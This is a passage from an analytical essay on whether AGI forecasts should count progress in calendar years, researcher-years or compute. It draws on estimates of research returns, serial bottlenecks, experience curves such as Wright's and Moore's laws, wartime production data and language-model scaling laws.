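Those shares give a rough value for λ if disruptive papers stand in for progress. A field of 1,000 papers a year produces about 88 highly disruptive papers, and a field of 100,000 produces about 600. When the number of papers rises a hundredfold, the number of highly disruptive ones therefore rises about sevenfold, so λ is about 0.4. With the looser definition of a disruptive paper, the number rises about 27-fold and λ is about 0.7.

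The calculation treats citations as a measure of progress, but a discovery can matter a great deal without changing whom people cite. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that small fields may explore until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which then allows them to grow. Field size still had a significant effect after they controlled for the passage of time.

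Forecasters who model AI research have chosen values in a similar range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the deliberately conservative estimate that a hundred times the research effort in one year would make progress about 30 times faster, which implies a λ of about 0.74. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation by AI, uses a default of 0.4, although one of its calculations uses 0.14. A λ between 0.4 and 0.75 is a fair reading of this evidence, but nobody has measured λ well for AI researchers.

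### Returns to research on AI software

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, used benchmark results in computer vision, language processing and learning on graphs, and found that the returns to extra machine learning researchers were falling quickly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho later measured progress by how much less computation or training data a program needs for the same result. Their estimates of r for software are much higher than for the American economy.

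| Field | r | Uncertainty | Growth of output divided by growth of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

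The last four rows give medians and 90% intervals. Each estimate uses only a single figure for average progress over several years and a count of authors, so it depends heavily on Erdil and colleagues' starting assumptions. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to the others because the Stockfish data are the best.

The final column shows the result of the shortcut that most later estimates use. The shortcut is exact only when effort and technology have both grown exponentially for a long time. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives 55/23, or 2.4, which is almost three times the result of the full calculation.

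The choice of whom to count matters even more. The efficiency of computer vision doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so an r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew by about 90% a year. Growth was this fast because Erdil and colleagues counted only people who published on computer vision with deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), a group that was tiny in 2012. If the relevant workforce is instead all AI researchers, which grew by 10% to 20% a year, the same progress gives an r between 5 and 10. Davidson's X, the number of doublings of compute worth one doubling of research, is the same quantity as r calculated with the wider count, which is why he arrived at 5.

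Estimates for language models vary just as widely. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) assume that algorithmic progress is threefold a year and compare it with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute after 2022. The table shows their inputs beside the plausible range for the whole field.

| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | r |
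|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and compute, with two-thirds of the weight on compute | 3.2× | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's staff alone | 2.3× | 1.3 |
| All AI researchers, fast growth | 1.2× | 6 |
| All AI researchers, slow growth | 1.1× | 12 |

Neither a company's staff nor the whole field is the right group to count. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI uses outside ideas and that language models depend on residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting only the company's staff therefore exaggerates the growth of effort and makes r too low. Counting everyone understates that growth and makes r too high if most outsiders work on problems that never help the largest models. An r of 12 is hard to believe, since one more doubling of the field would then make algorithms about four thousand times as efficient.

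Work from 2026 updates these inputs but doesn't settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates of progress into a factor of about 2.5 a year. The main one measures how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. With laboratory staff growing 2.3 to 2.4 times a year, this puts r slightly above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5 times a year for small models to 3.5 times for everything developers do to improve a model. For the same growth in effort, r is about three times as high with the top estimate as with the bottom one.

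*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that in all the estimates for AI, some gains that came from chips may also be attributed to researchers, because compute and software improved together throughout the period. Correcting for that would lower r by an amount that depends on how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other.

The equation also assumes that the difficulty of finding ideas rises smoothly, but *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Evans, 2026) finds a more uneven pattern in AI. Each breakthrough since AlexNet increased the number of ideas the field could support, and researchers used them up faster than they had after the previous one. So the value of an extra researcher depends on how recently someone opened a new line of work, and a single value of φ averages over these changes.

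### What falling returns mean for the unit

Under these estimates, a single researcher-year is a poor choice of trial. If equal percentage gains in chip density had equal chances of reaching some unknown goal, a researcher-year in the 2010s would have been about one-eighteenth as likely to reach it as one in the early 1970s. Counting each researcher-year equally requires φ to be 1, and the Stockfish estimate is about seven standard errors below that. Davidson's 1% trials avoid the problem for any value of r.

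This is fortunate, since estimates of r for AI range from below 1 to about 12. But his forecast assumes that a doubling of research is worth as much in AI as in other fields. Someone who thought r was unusually high in AI, and that progress can be compared across fields, would want a higher forecast than his.

If crowding makes λ less than 1, each year adds L^λ to the running total instead of L, so a year with twice the researchers adds less than twice as much. This doesn't change the forecast while growth is steady, but it does when hiring surges. Suppose that AI research grew by 11% a year until 2020 and then by 25% a year for ten years. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI within those ten years is 7.6% if λ is 1 and 6.3% if λ is 0.4. Without the surge it would be 5.1%. If λ is 0.4, a forecaster who ignores crowding therefore overestimates the effect of the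 surge by about a factor of two, but overestimates the chance of AGI by little more than one percentage point.

### When calendar years would be right

Calendar years would be the better unit if λ were near 0, meaning that extra people made almost no difference to the speed of research. Progress would then respond very slowly to faster hiring. When a workforce begins to grow by 11% a year, progress gets roughly halfway to its new steady rate in 7 years if λ is 1, 17 years if λ is 0.4 and 66 years if λ is 0.1. With a λ of 0.1, AI's fast growth since 1956 would have had only about half its eventual effect by now, and a count of years would be nearly as good as a count of researchers.

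Calendar years count equally only if λ is 0 and φ is 1, so that technology improves by a fixed percentage each year however many researchers there are. If λ is 0 but ideas get harder to find, progress slows over time, and it is natural to count each 1% increase in the time since research began as one trial. The field's eleventh year would then contain about ten trials and its seventy-first fewer than two.

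The evidence isn't strong enough to justify counting effort in calendar years. The American data are compatible with a λ of 0, but also with almost any other value. The Stockfish data are the only data here precise enough to test both conditions, and they count against both. A convincing case for calendar years would need evidence that fields that hired quickly advanced no faster than fields that did not, or that a sudden cut in effort left progress unchanged.

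The estimates are least reliable for workforces growing as fast as those of AI companies. Most come from workforces that grew by a few percent a year, while some leading companies more than double their staff annually. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation places no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress from a large enough workforce. But researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a very fast expansion, λ could therefore be well below the values anyone has measured.

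## Which parts of research cannot be hurried?

A plant breeder who wants to know how well a new wheat survives the winter has to wait through the winter, however many assistants they hire. A step that takes a fixed time regardless of how many people or chips a project adds is a serial bottleneck. The crowding exponent λ does not impose a minimum time. If serial bottlenecks set the pace of AI research, each year brings about the same progress whatever the size of the field, so forecasters should count calendar years.

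The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the standard argument in 1967, about programs that run on many processors at once. If a share f of a job must run in sequence and N workers split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N).

Suppose a project would take one researcher ten years, and one of those years is spent on experiments that must be done one after another, so the serial fraction f is 0.1. Ten researchers who split the other nine years of work evenly would finish in 1.9 years, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred researchers would finish 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed tenfold, because the serial experiments still take a year however many researchers there are.

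A growing field gets most of the possible speedup early. If f, the share of the work that more researchers cannot speed up, was 0.1 for the researchers of 1956 and the workforce then grew by 11% a year, the field was a hundred times as large by 2000, and later growth could have raised its speed by at most another 9%. Counting calendar years from 2000 onward would therefore measure effort almost exactly.

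In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Researchers do the same. If a field spends a tenth of each year waiting and a hundred researchers do different work the rest of the time, they get through about 90 times as much as one person would. The extra work helps a great deal if nobody knows which of many approaches will succeed, because researchers can try them side by side, but it is wasted if reaching AGI requires a single known chain of steps.

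### The price of saving time

The economist F. M. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) compares trying several approaches to a problem at once with trying them one at a time. In the model, each approach takes one period, costs the same and has the same independent chance of success. If there are ten approaches and each has a 20% chance, the project has an 89% chance of success. A sponsor who tries all ten at once pays for ten and finishes in one period. A sponsor who tries them one at a time and stops at the first success pays for 4.5 approaches and takes 4.5 periods on average. Trying them all at once therefore costs a little over twice as much but takes less than a quarter of the time.

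Each further cut in the schedule adds more to the cost than the last. If each approach has a 5% chance of success, a sponsor who wants to be 95% sure that at least one succeeds has to plan for 60 of them. If they are spread evenly over three periods, the sponsor pays for 30 on average, because an early success often makes the later ones unnecessary. The average rises to 36 with two periods and 60 with one.

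Haste costs even more if people learn from failures, because nobody can use the lessons of the first approach to improve the second when both start on the same day. Scherer also considered effects that favour working in parallel, such as teams exchanging ideas or competing with each other, but doubted that they were strong enough to reverse the result. In his model, spending more money can never shorten the schedule below the time a single approach takes, which is one period. This minimum is the serial bottleneck.

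Scherer's results are mathematical, and he warned that the trade-off between time and cost was exceptionally difficult to measure because nobody repeats a research project under controlled conditions. Mansfield and colleagues collected data on 29 product innovations. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues remark that economists had little or no information on how far extra spending could shorten such projects. A companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), examines how steeply cost rises as the time falls, and how far firms overlap stages that would otherwise follow one another. Its comparison of actual schedules with the most profitable ones relies on managers' estimates, which may be wrong about schedules that nobody tried.

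*Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a later study of twenty projects that set up factories abroad with American technology, also found that faster projects cost more. Speeding up added more to the cost of large projects and of those using technology that nobody had yet commercialised. A project to build AGI would be both large and new, so if the pattern carries over, extra money would shorten it less than it shortens ordinary product development.

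### Late software projects

The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a project's cost grows with the number of people times the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking to each other, as they can when reaping wheat. Programmers have to coordinate, and if everyone must deal with everyone else, a team of four has six pairs and a team of a hundred has 4,950. Programmers also have to find errors one after another, since one often hides the next.

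In Brooks's example, a manager gives a job of twelve person-months to three people and allows four months. The first of four milestones takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people doing the planned work. That leaves five people with more than seven person-months of work to do in the final month, and the project finishes about as late as it would have without the newcomers. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, although he called this an outrageous oversimplification.

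An article in *Communications of the ACM* (2019) dismisses Brooks's law as a description of bad management. It relies on studies collected by the software writer Steve McConnell, in which extra staff shortened projects, but by no more than 25% of a well-planned schedule. In Amdahl's formula, that limit corresponds to a serial fraction f of 0.75. This is strong evidence for serial bottlenecks within a single project, but much weaker evidence for them across a whole field, where hundreds of teams of sensible size can each work on something different.

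### Crash programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much a government can speed up research by spending money. It began in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, at a cost of about $2 billion. The project was a very large example of Scherer's parallel strategy. Because nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, its managers paid for several at once, including three methods of enriching uranium as well as reactors to make plutonium.

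The physicists still had to wait for some things. In 1944 they measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it would set off their planned bomb too early. The tiny samples they had made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, had not revealed the problem. Extra physicists could not have made that measurement before the reactor was running. The Los Alamos laboratory then reorganised around a different design, which it tested a year later.

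xAI recently built Colossus, the data centre where it trained Grok 3, in 122 days. A data centre of that size usually takes one to two years.

People remember the crash programmes that worked better than those that failed, so these cases overstate what money can do. When the United States declared war on cancer in 1971, some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, but no cure came. The successes also began from favourable positions. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and xAI was building a kind of facility that other companies had built before. Money speeds up research most when people already know roughly what to build, and whether they know this is the most disputed point about AGI.

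### What AI developers wait for

The most obvious wait is for a model to train. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Developers have a reason to stop lengthening their runs, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who starts later can do more with each day of training.

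The best length follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants the strongest possible model by a fixed date, and a given budget does G times as much useful work for each year the developer delays the start. A run of T years then does an amount of useful work proportional to T × G^(−T), which is largest when

T = 1/ln(G).

Epoch AI uses a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 35% gain from cheaper chips, so the combined yearly gain, G, is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of about 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, the longest runs would reach this limit in May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

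This limit is economic, and developers in a hurry can finish training well before it by using more chips. Training time is therefore less fixed than the length of a winter. But researchers often need to see how one model turned out before they design the next, and those waits add up.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining matters in a scenario where AI systems have taken over AI research and progress feeds on itself. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats each cycle as two steps, improving the software and then training a new model. To double the pace, developers have to halve the time each step takes. On Forethought's central estimate, halving the first takes five doublings of software efficiency. Halving the second takes one more, because doubled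 efficiency lets developers train an equally good model in half the time. Retraining therefore raises the requirement from five doublings to six, a delay of about 20%.

A cruder simulation in the same note gives a much longer delay. It starts with a 100-day training run when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, and the acceleration takes about 16 months instead of 5. With an initial run of 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time. The results differ because the first calculation lets developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. A fixed wait that barely slows a slowly growing field can therefore take up most of the time in a sudden surge.

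Building a data centre takes longer than a training run. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one drawing a gigawatt takes about 2.1 years to build, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over one year to about 3.6. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show construction beginning, so these figures leave out the time a company spends finding land, money and electricity. Lead times also grow with the size of the investment, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

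| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A fixed wait need not slow growth. If a company orders every data centre two years ahead, its stock of computing power lags its orders by two years but grows just as fast. Growth slows if the waits get longer, or if investors want to see what one data centre earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI expects both, with each tenfold rise in compute adding about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of compute, worth more than $15 billion in 2025, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have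 reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035. Sales of new AI chips have shown no such slowdown since 2024.

Training researchers also takes time. Brooks pointed out that a team cannot finish a newcomer's training sooner by dividing it among its members, and a new researcher usually needs several years of study before joining a team. In a field that grows by 11% a year, about a tenth of the researchers are in their first year. At a company that doubles its staff every year, half the researchers are in their first year and the other half have to teach them.

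Research may also have to wait for data, if AI systems have to learn each job from millions of recorded examples that take years to gather. Forethought examined this possibility in a separate article and doubted it would stop progress from accelerating.

### Steps that have to follow one another

AGI may need a series of discoveries, each of which researchers can look for only after making the previous one. Davidson simulated this case by treating each step as his simple model treated AGI, with its own unknown difficulty. Researchers can complete at most one step per trial, which here is a calendar year, so if there are ten steps, AGI cannot arrive in the first nine years.

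He again sets the probability of AGI within the first hundred years to match his simple model. As in his model of several independent achievements, probability moves from the early decades to later ones. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI passes the simple model's after about 50 years of effort, which for AI means around 2006. From then on the two yearly chances stay within about a factor of two, so the forecast for 2036 changes little and, if anything, rises.

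This is surprising, since a long chain of steps sounds like a reason for pessimism. But after 64 years without AGI, the person in isolation knows only that the chain is unfinished. There might be nine steps left or only one, and the possibility that only one is left keeps the forecast probability of AGI from falling much.

The result also depends on fixing the chance of success within a hundred years. If someone instead assumed that AGI needs so many steps that a century of work had almost no chance of completing them, the forecast for 2036 would be very low. Davidson thinks it would have been unreasonable to be confident of this in 1956, though he gives the view some weight.

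Counting effort in calendar years is right only if the steps of research take a fixed time as well as coming in a fixed order. Ten discoveries might have to come one after another, but each could still arrive twice as fast with more researchers.

### Do past growth rates already include the delays?

A defender of researcher-years can reply that scientists in every field have always waited for experiments and trained students, and that Davidson took his first-trial probability of 1/300 partly from the record of such fields. A forecaster who also subtracted something for these delays would therefore be counting them twice.

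The reply fails for compute because, until about 2020, AI developers could rent most of the chips they needed at short notice. Building data centres and power plants therefore hardly slowed the growth of compute up to then. Anyone who extends that growth into the 2030s has to allow for those delays.

When we count effort in researcher-years, the reply is right about a field that grows at a typical rate, because the 1/300 already allows for the usual delays. But Davidson's speed-up factor of 2.48 for AI assumes that waiting times shrink along with everything else, which isn't true of waits of fixed length.

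Amdahl's formula, with 2.48 in place of N, gives a rough correction. If a share f of a typical year's progress depends on steps of fixed length, the speed-up factor falls from 2.48 to 1/(f + (1 − f)/2.48). The table shows the effect on Davidson's central forecast from the end of 2020.

| Share of progress that depends on fixed waits | Speed-up factor | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (researcher-years) | 2.48 | 8.0% |
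| 10% | 2.16 | 7.3% |
| 25% | 1.81 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 1.43 | 5.5% |
| 75% | 1.18 | 4.8% |
| 100% (calendar years) | 1.00 | 4.2% |

If AI research as a whole were as hard to hurry as a single software project, f would be 0.75 and the forecast would be close to the calendar-year figure. The true share is probably well below 0.75, because many teams work at once and can start new projects while they wait for results. Nobody has measured it. A good first step would be to use laboratory records to compare how long researchers wait for training runs and experiments in years of slow and fast hiring.

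## Did time or effort better predict progress in other technologies?

Nobody has measured how much of AI's progress would have come with time alone, but economists and engineers have tried to measure this for dozens of other products. Their task is easier because companies and governments record how many units a factory makes and what each one costs.

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Early studies put the fall at about 20%. If x is cumulative production, meaning all the units made so far, Wright's law is

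cost = B · x^(−w),

where B is a constant and a larger w means a steeper fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a 20% fall corresponds to a w of about 0.32.

The rival rule is a general form of Moore's law, which originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip. In the general form, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces:

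cost = B · e^(−μt),

where t is the number of years and μ is the rate of decline.

These rules correspond to two of Davidson's ways of counting trials. Under Wright's law, technology grows as a power of cumulative production, just as it grew as a power of total research in the research equation. If equal percentage improvements have equal chances of leading to AGI, Wright's law supports counting 1% increases in a running total, and Moore's law supports counting years.

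### Why steady growth hides the difference

In 1979 an engineer named Sahal pointed out that a product can easily obey both laws. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A · e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = B · (x/A)^(−μ/g).

This is Wright's law with w = μ/g, the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative production grows.

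*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of solar panel data, in which the price fell at a continuous rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. The ratio of these rates gives a Wright's law exponent, w, of 0.38, so each doubling of production cut the price by 23%. Production doubled every 2.2 years, and Moore's law also gives a 23% price fall over 2.2 years. The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. The table shows the price after ten more years, as a share of today's price.

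| What happens to production | Cumulative production multiplies by | Price under Moore's law | Price under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total keeps doubling every 2.2 years | 24 | 30% | 30% |
| The total doubles every 1.1 years | 580 | 30% | 9% |
| Factories make the same number every year | 3.7 | 30% | 61% |

For the same reason, AI's own history cannot separate a count of years from a count of research if the workforce has grown steadily.

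Comparing products that grew at different speeds helps a little, and Davidson's speed-up factor relies on such a comparison. Of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues list, the four whose cumulative production grew fastest (laser diodes, memory chips, hard disks and transistors) are also the four whose costs fell fastest. But cumulative production grew slightly faster for wind turbines than for solar panels, while the cost of wind turbines fell only about a third as fast. Milk became about 2% cheaper a year while its cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year, so most of that progress presumably came from something other than practice.

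### Testing the laws on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data available by some past year and then forecasting the cost in later years. Repeating this for every possible pair of years gave 37,745 forecast errors.

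Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. The errors of Moore's law grew faster with longer forecasts, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Under the study's error model, a typical forecast ten years ahead was off by a factor of about 1.5 with either law. The size of the error depended about ten times as much on which technology was being forecast as on which law was used.

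They also tested a rule in which cost depends on this year's output alone. It did worse than the others over short periods, which suggests that past production has some effect beyond the savings from large factories. Another rule, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Lafond and colleagues used most of the same data but looked at changes from year to year. They fitted each law to six years of data and forecast up to twenty years ahead. Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts were usually off in the same direction by similar amounts.

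Wright's law also had an unfair advantage in these tests, because its forecasts used the production that factories later achieved, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Moore's law needs only past costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it to forecast costs for 53 technologies and to estimate how wrong the forecasts were likely to be. A forecast of AGI that counts researchers or compute has the same problem as Wright's law, because the forecaster has to guess how fast they will grow.

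The close result mostly reflects how smoothly cumulative production grows. A forecaster can separate the effect of production from the effect of time only when production speeds up or slows down, and adding up past output smooths out most of those changes. Under a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues, if yearly output grows by 10% on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output swings by only about 2 points. Total researcher-years are also cumulative, so their effect is just as hard to separate from that of time.

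Some earlier studies found a clearer difference. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which Wright's law predicted far better than a time trend. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and others, which measured experience by the number of patents granted in a field each year. Costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. This result favours time, and it is more relevant to AI because patents are closer to research effort than factory output is. But patents, like papers, are a product of research and only a rough guide to how many people did it.

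### Weapons production in the Second World War

Even if Wright's law clearly made the better predictions, that would not show that production makes things cheaper, since people also buy more of a product when its price falls. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model from the economist William Nordhaus to explain the problem. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds another 2% to demand. Production then grows by 30% a year, and Sahal's formula gives a w of 10/30, or 0.33. Each doubling of production appears to cut the cost by about 21%, almost exactly the figure from the early aircraft studies, even though production has no effect on cost in this example.

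Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore looked for a case where output changed for outside reasons, and chose American military production. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the size of orders depended far more on battlefield needs than on the price of weapons. Output also rose, levelled off and fell, instead of growing exponentially. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour hours needed per car kept falling.

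A single product like this still fits both laws, because cumulative production and time were both increasing. The estimates come from combining hundreds of products whose output followed different paths. For each set of data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer fitted the equation

monthly fall in cost = a + b × monthly growth in cumulative production,

so that a is the part that came with time and the rest came with experience. In the data on labour, for example, cumulative production grew by 20.1% a month and b was 0.217, which accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall. The other 2.2 points came with time.

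| Data | Average fall per month | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 6.6% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of army procurement | 0.8% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. This is the best evidence on the question, but the shares are imprecise. Their *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) reports how the shares change under other assumptions. If factories gradually lose what they learned, the share due to time in the labour data rises from 33% to as much as 46%. If each branch of procurement has its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappears, although the new estimate is too uncertain to rule out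 the original one.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had to estimate from historical records how much of each product Americans had made before the war, and their results depend on these estimates. If the estimates for the contract data were twenty times too high, time would explain the whole fall in prices, but errors of a factor of two would change little. The count of researcher-years since 1956 depends on a similar guess.

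Better machinery may account for part of the progress credited to experience. The economist Peter Thompson found that better equipment explained most of the gains in building Liberty cargo ships, which earlier studies had credited to learning on the job. The share credited to time includes everything that would have made a product cheaper without more production of it, such as ideas from other industries. Military research grew quickly during the war, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not find monthly research figures for each product. Some of the progress they attribute to time therefore probably came from other people's effort, which a count of years would not measure.

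A sudden surge can also reduce efficiency elsewhere. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which measures output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945. Weapons became much cheaper to make over the same period.

### How far this applies to AI

If AI research behaved like wartime factories, between a third and 60% of a typical year's progress would come from the passage of time, and only the rest would scale with Davidson's speed-up factor of 2.48. The overall speed-up would then be between 1.6 and 2.0, and the central forecast for AGI by 2036 would be 6% to 7%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years and 8% for researcher-years. This is only a rough guide, because AI research differs from factory work in several relevant ways.

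These studies measure gradual improvement in products that already exist. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Wartime production also largely used fixed designs. Boeing, for example, froze the design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of 6,981 aircraft. AI researchers change the design all the time, and nobody knows which design would produce AGI.

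The databases also leave out the period before a product exists. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of price and production data for each technology, so their data couldn't include a product that nobody had managed to make. The closest parallel to AGI is a technology still in the laboratory. Funk and Magee, cited by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, found that some technologies improved rapidly before anyone sold them. Production experience can't explain that progress, but research or advances in other fields might.

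Cumulative production is also a poor substitute for research effort. Nagy and colleagues use it as a stand-in for all the effort put into a technology, which is reasonable if research budgets grow along with sales. But much of the learning in a factory comes from repeating the same task, and researchers learn much less that way. Economists' direct estimates of the returns to research, such as those for chess programs, are therefore better evidence about researcher-years than any experience curve.

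A sudden change in the growth of effort could show whether time or effort better predicts progress. Nagy and colleagues observe that if solar production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would predict no change in the rate. Their database has too few such breaks to test this, but AI has had one. On a logarithmic scale, training compute has grown about 3.5 times as fast since 2010 as it did before. Progress should have sped up by about the same factor if it follows compute, and not at all if it follows the calendar.

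The break is much weaker for researchers. Cumulative researcher-years have probably grown only a little faster since 2012 than before, if at all, so we could hardly tell from even a perfect record of AI progress whether researcher-years or calendar years predict it better.

Unlike wartime production, companies' spending on AI rose partly because the technology was improving, just as people buy more solar panels when the price falls. In Nordhaus's example, this kind of response alone made production look like the cause of progress when it had no effect. A test based on any speed-up in AI since 2010 therefore probably overstates how much of the progress came from the extra compute.

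## Is compute what drives AI progress?

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation won in the end, by a large margin. A researcher who takes the available compute as fixed can improve a program mainly by building in human knowledge. But compute gets cheaper so quickly that, in slightly more time than a typical project lasts, a general method with far more of it does better. Sutton gives the example of chess, where the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to teach programs how grandmasters think.

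Sutton's argument is about which methods work best, and it doesn't establish how much progress a given amount of compute produces. It is also compatible with counting calendar years, because the price of compute has fallen at a fairly steady rate. To justify compute as the unit of effort, a forecaster needs evidence that progress would slow down if growth in compute did.

### Scaling laws

The most exact relation between compute and results comes from language models. During training, a model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad the guesses are on average. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022:

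loss = E + P/N^a + Q/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P and Q are constants. E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data are, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponents a and b are both close to 0.3.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a hundred times as much compute can use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. This roughly halves each of the last two terms, which together make up the avoidable error, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A hundredfold increase is 463 of Davidson's 1% trials, so every 463 trials remove about half of the remaining avoidable error, whether compute goes from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Counting compute in percentages assumes this kind of pattern.

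Compute alone is not enough even in this formula. If a developer runs out of data, D stays fixed, and a larger model can shrink only the term with N in it. The formula also predicts loss, not ability, so we cannot use it to work out how low the loss must be before a model can do an accountant's job.

The nearest equivalent for ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, so each fivefold increase has come with about the same gain. This is consistent with equal percentage increases in compute producing equal gains in score. But compute grew steadily over the period, so we can't use the index to separate its effect from that of time.

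The index also provides some evidence against training compute as the driver of progress. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, and nobody has found that the growth rate of training compute more than doubled in 2024. The index has risen about 20 points since Grok 4 set the last known record for training compute, so developers evidently found other ways to improve their models.

### Models of the same age

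Some developers train a family of models of different sizes at about the same time and with the same algorithms, so differences in ability within the family cannot come from the passage of time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the models within each of two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

Whitfill and colleagues measured ability by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. They tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other models' horizons from benchmark scores.

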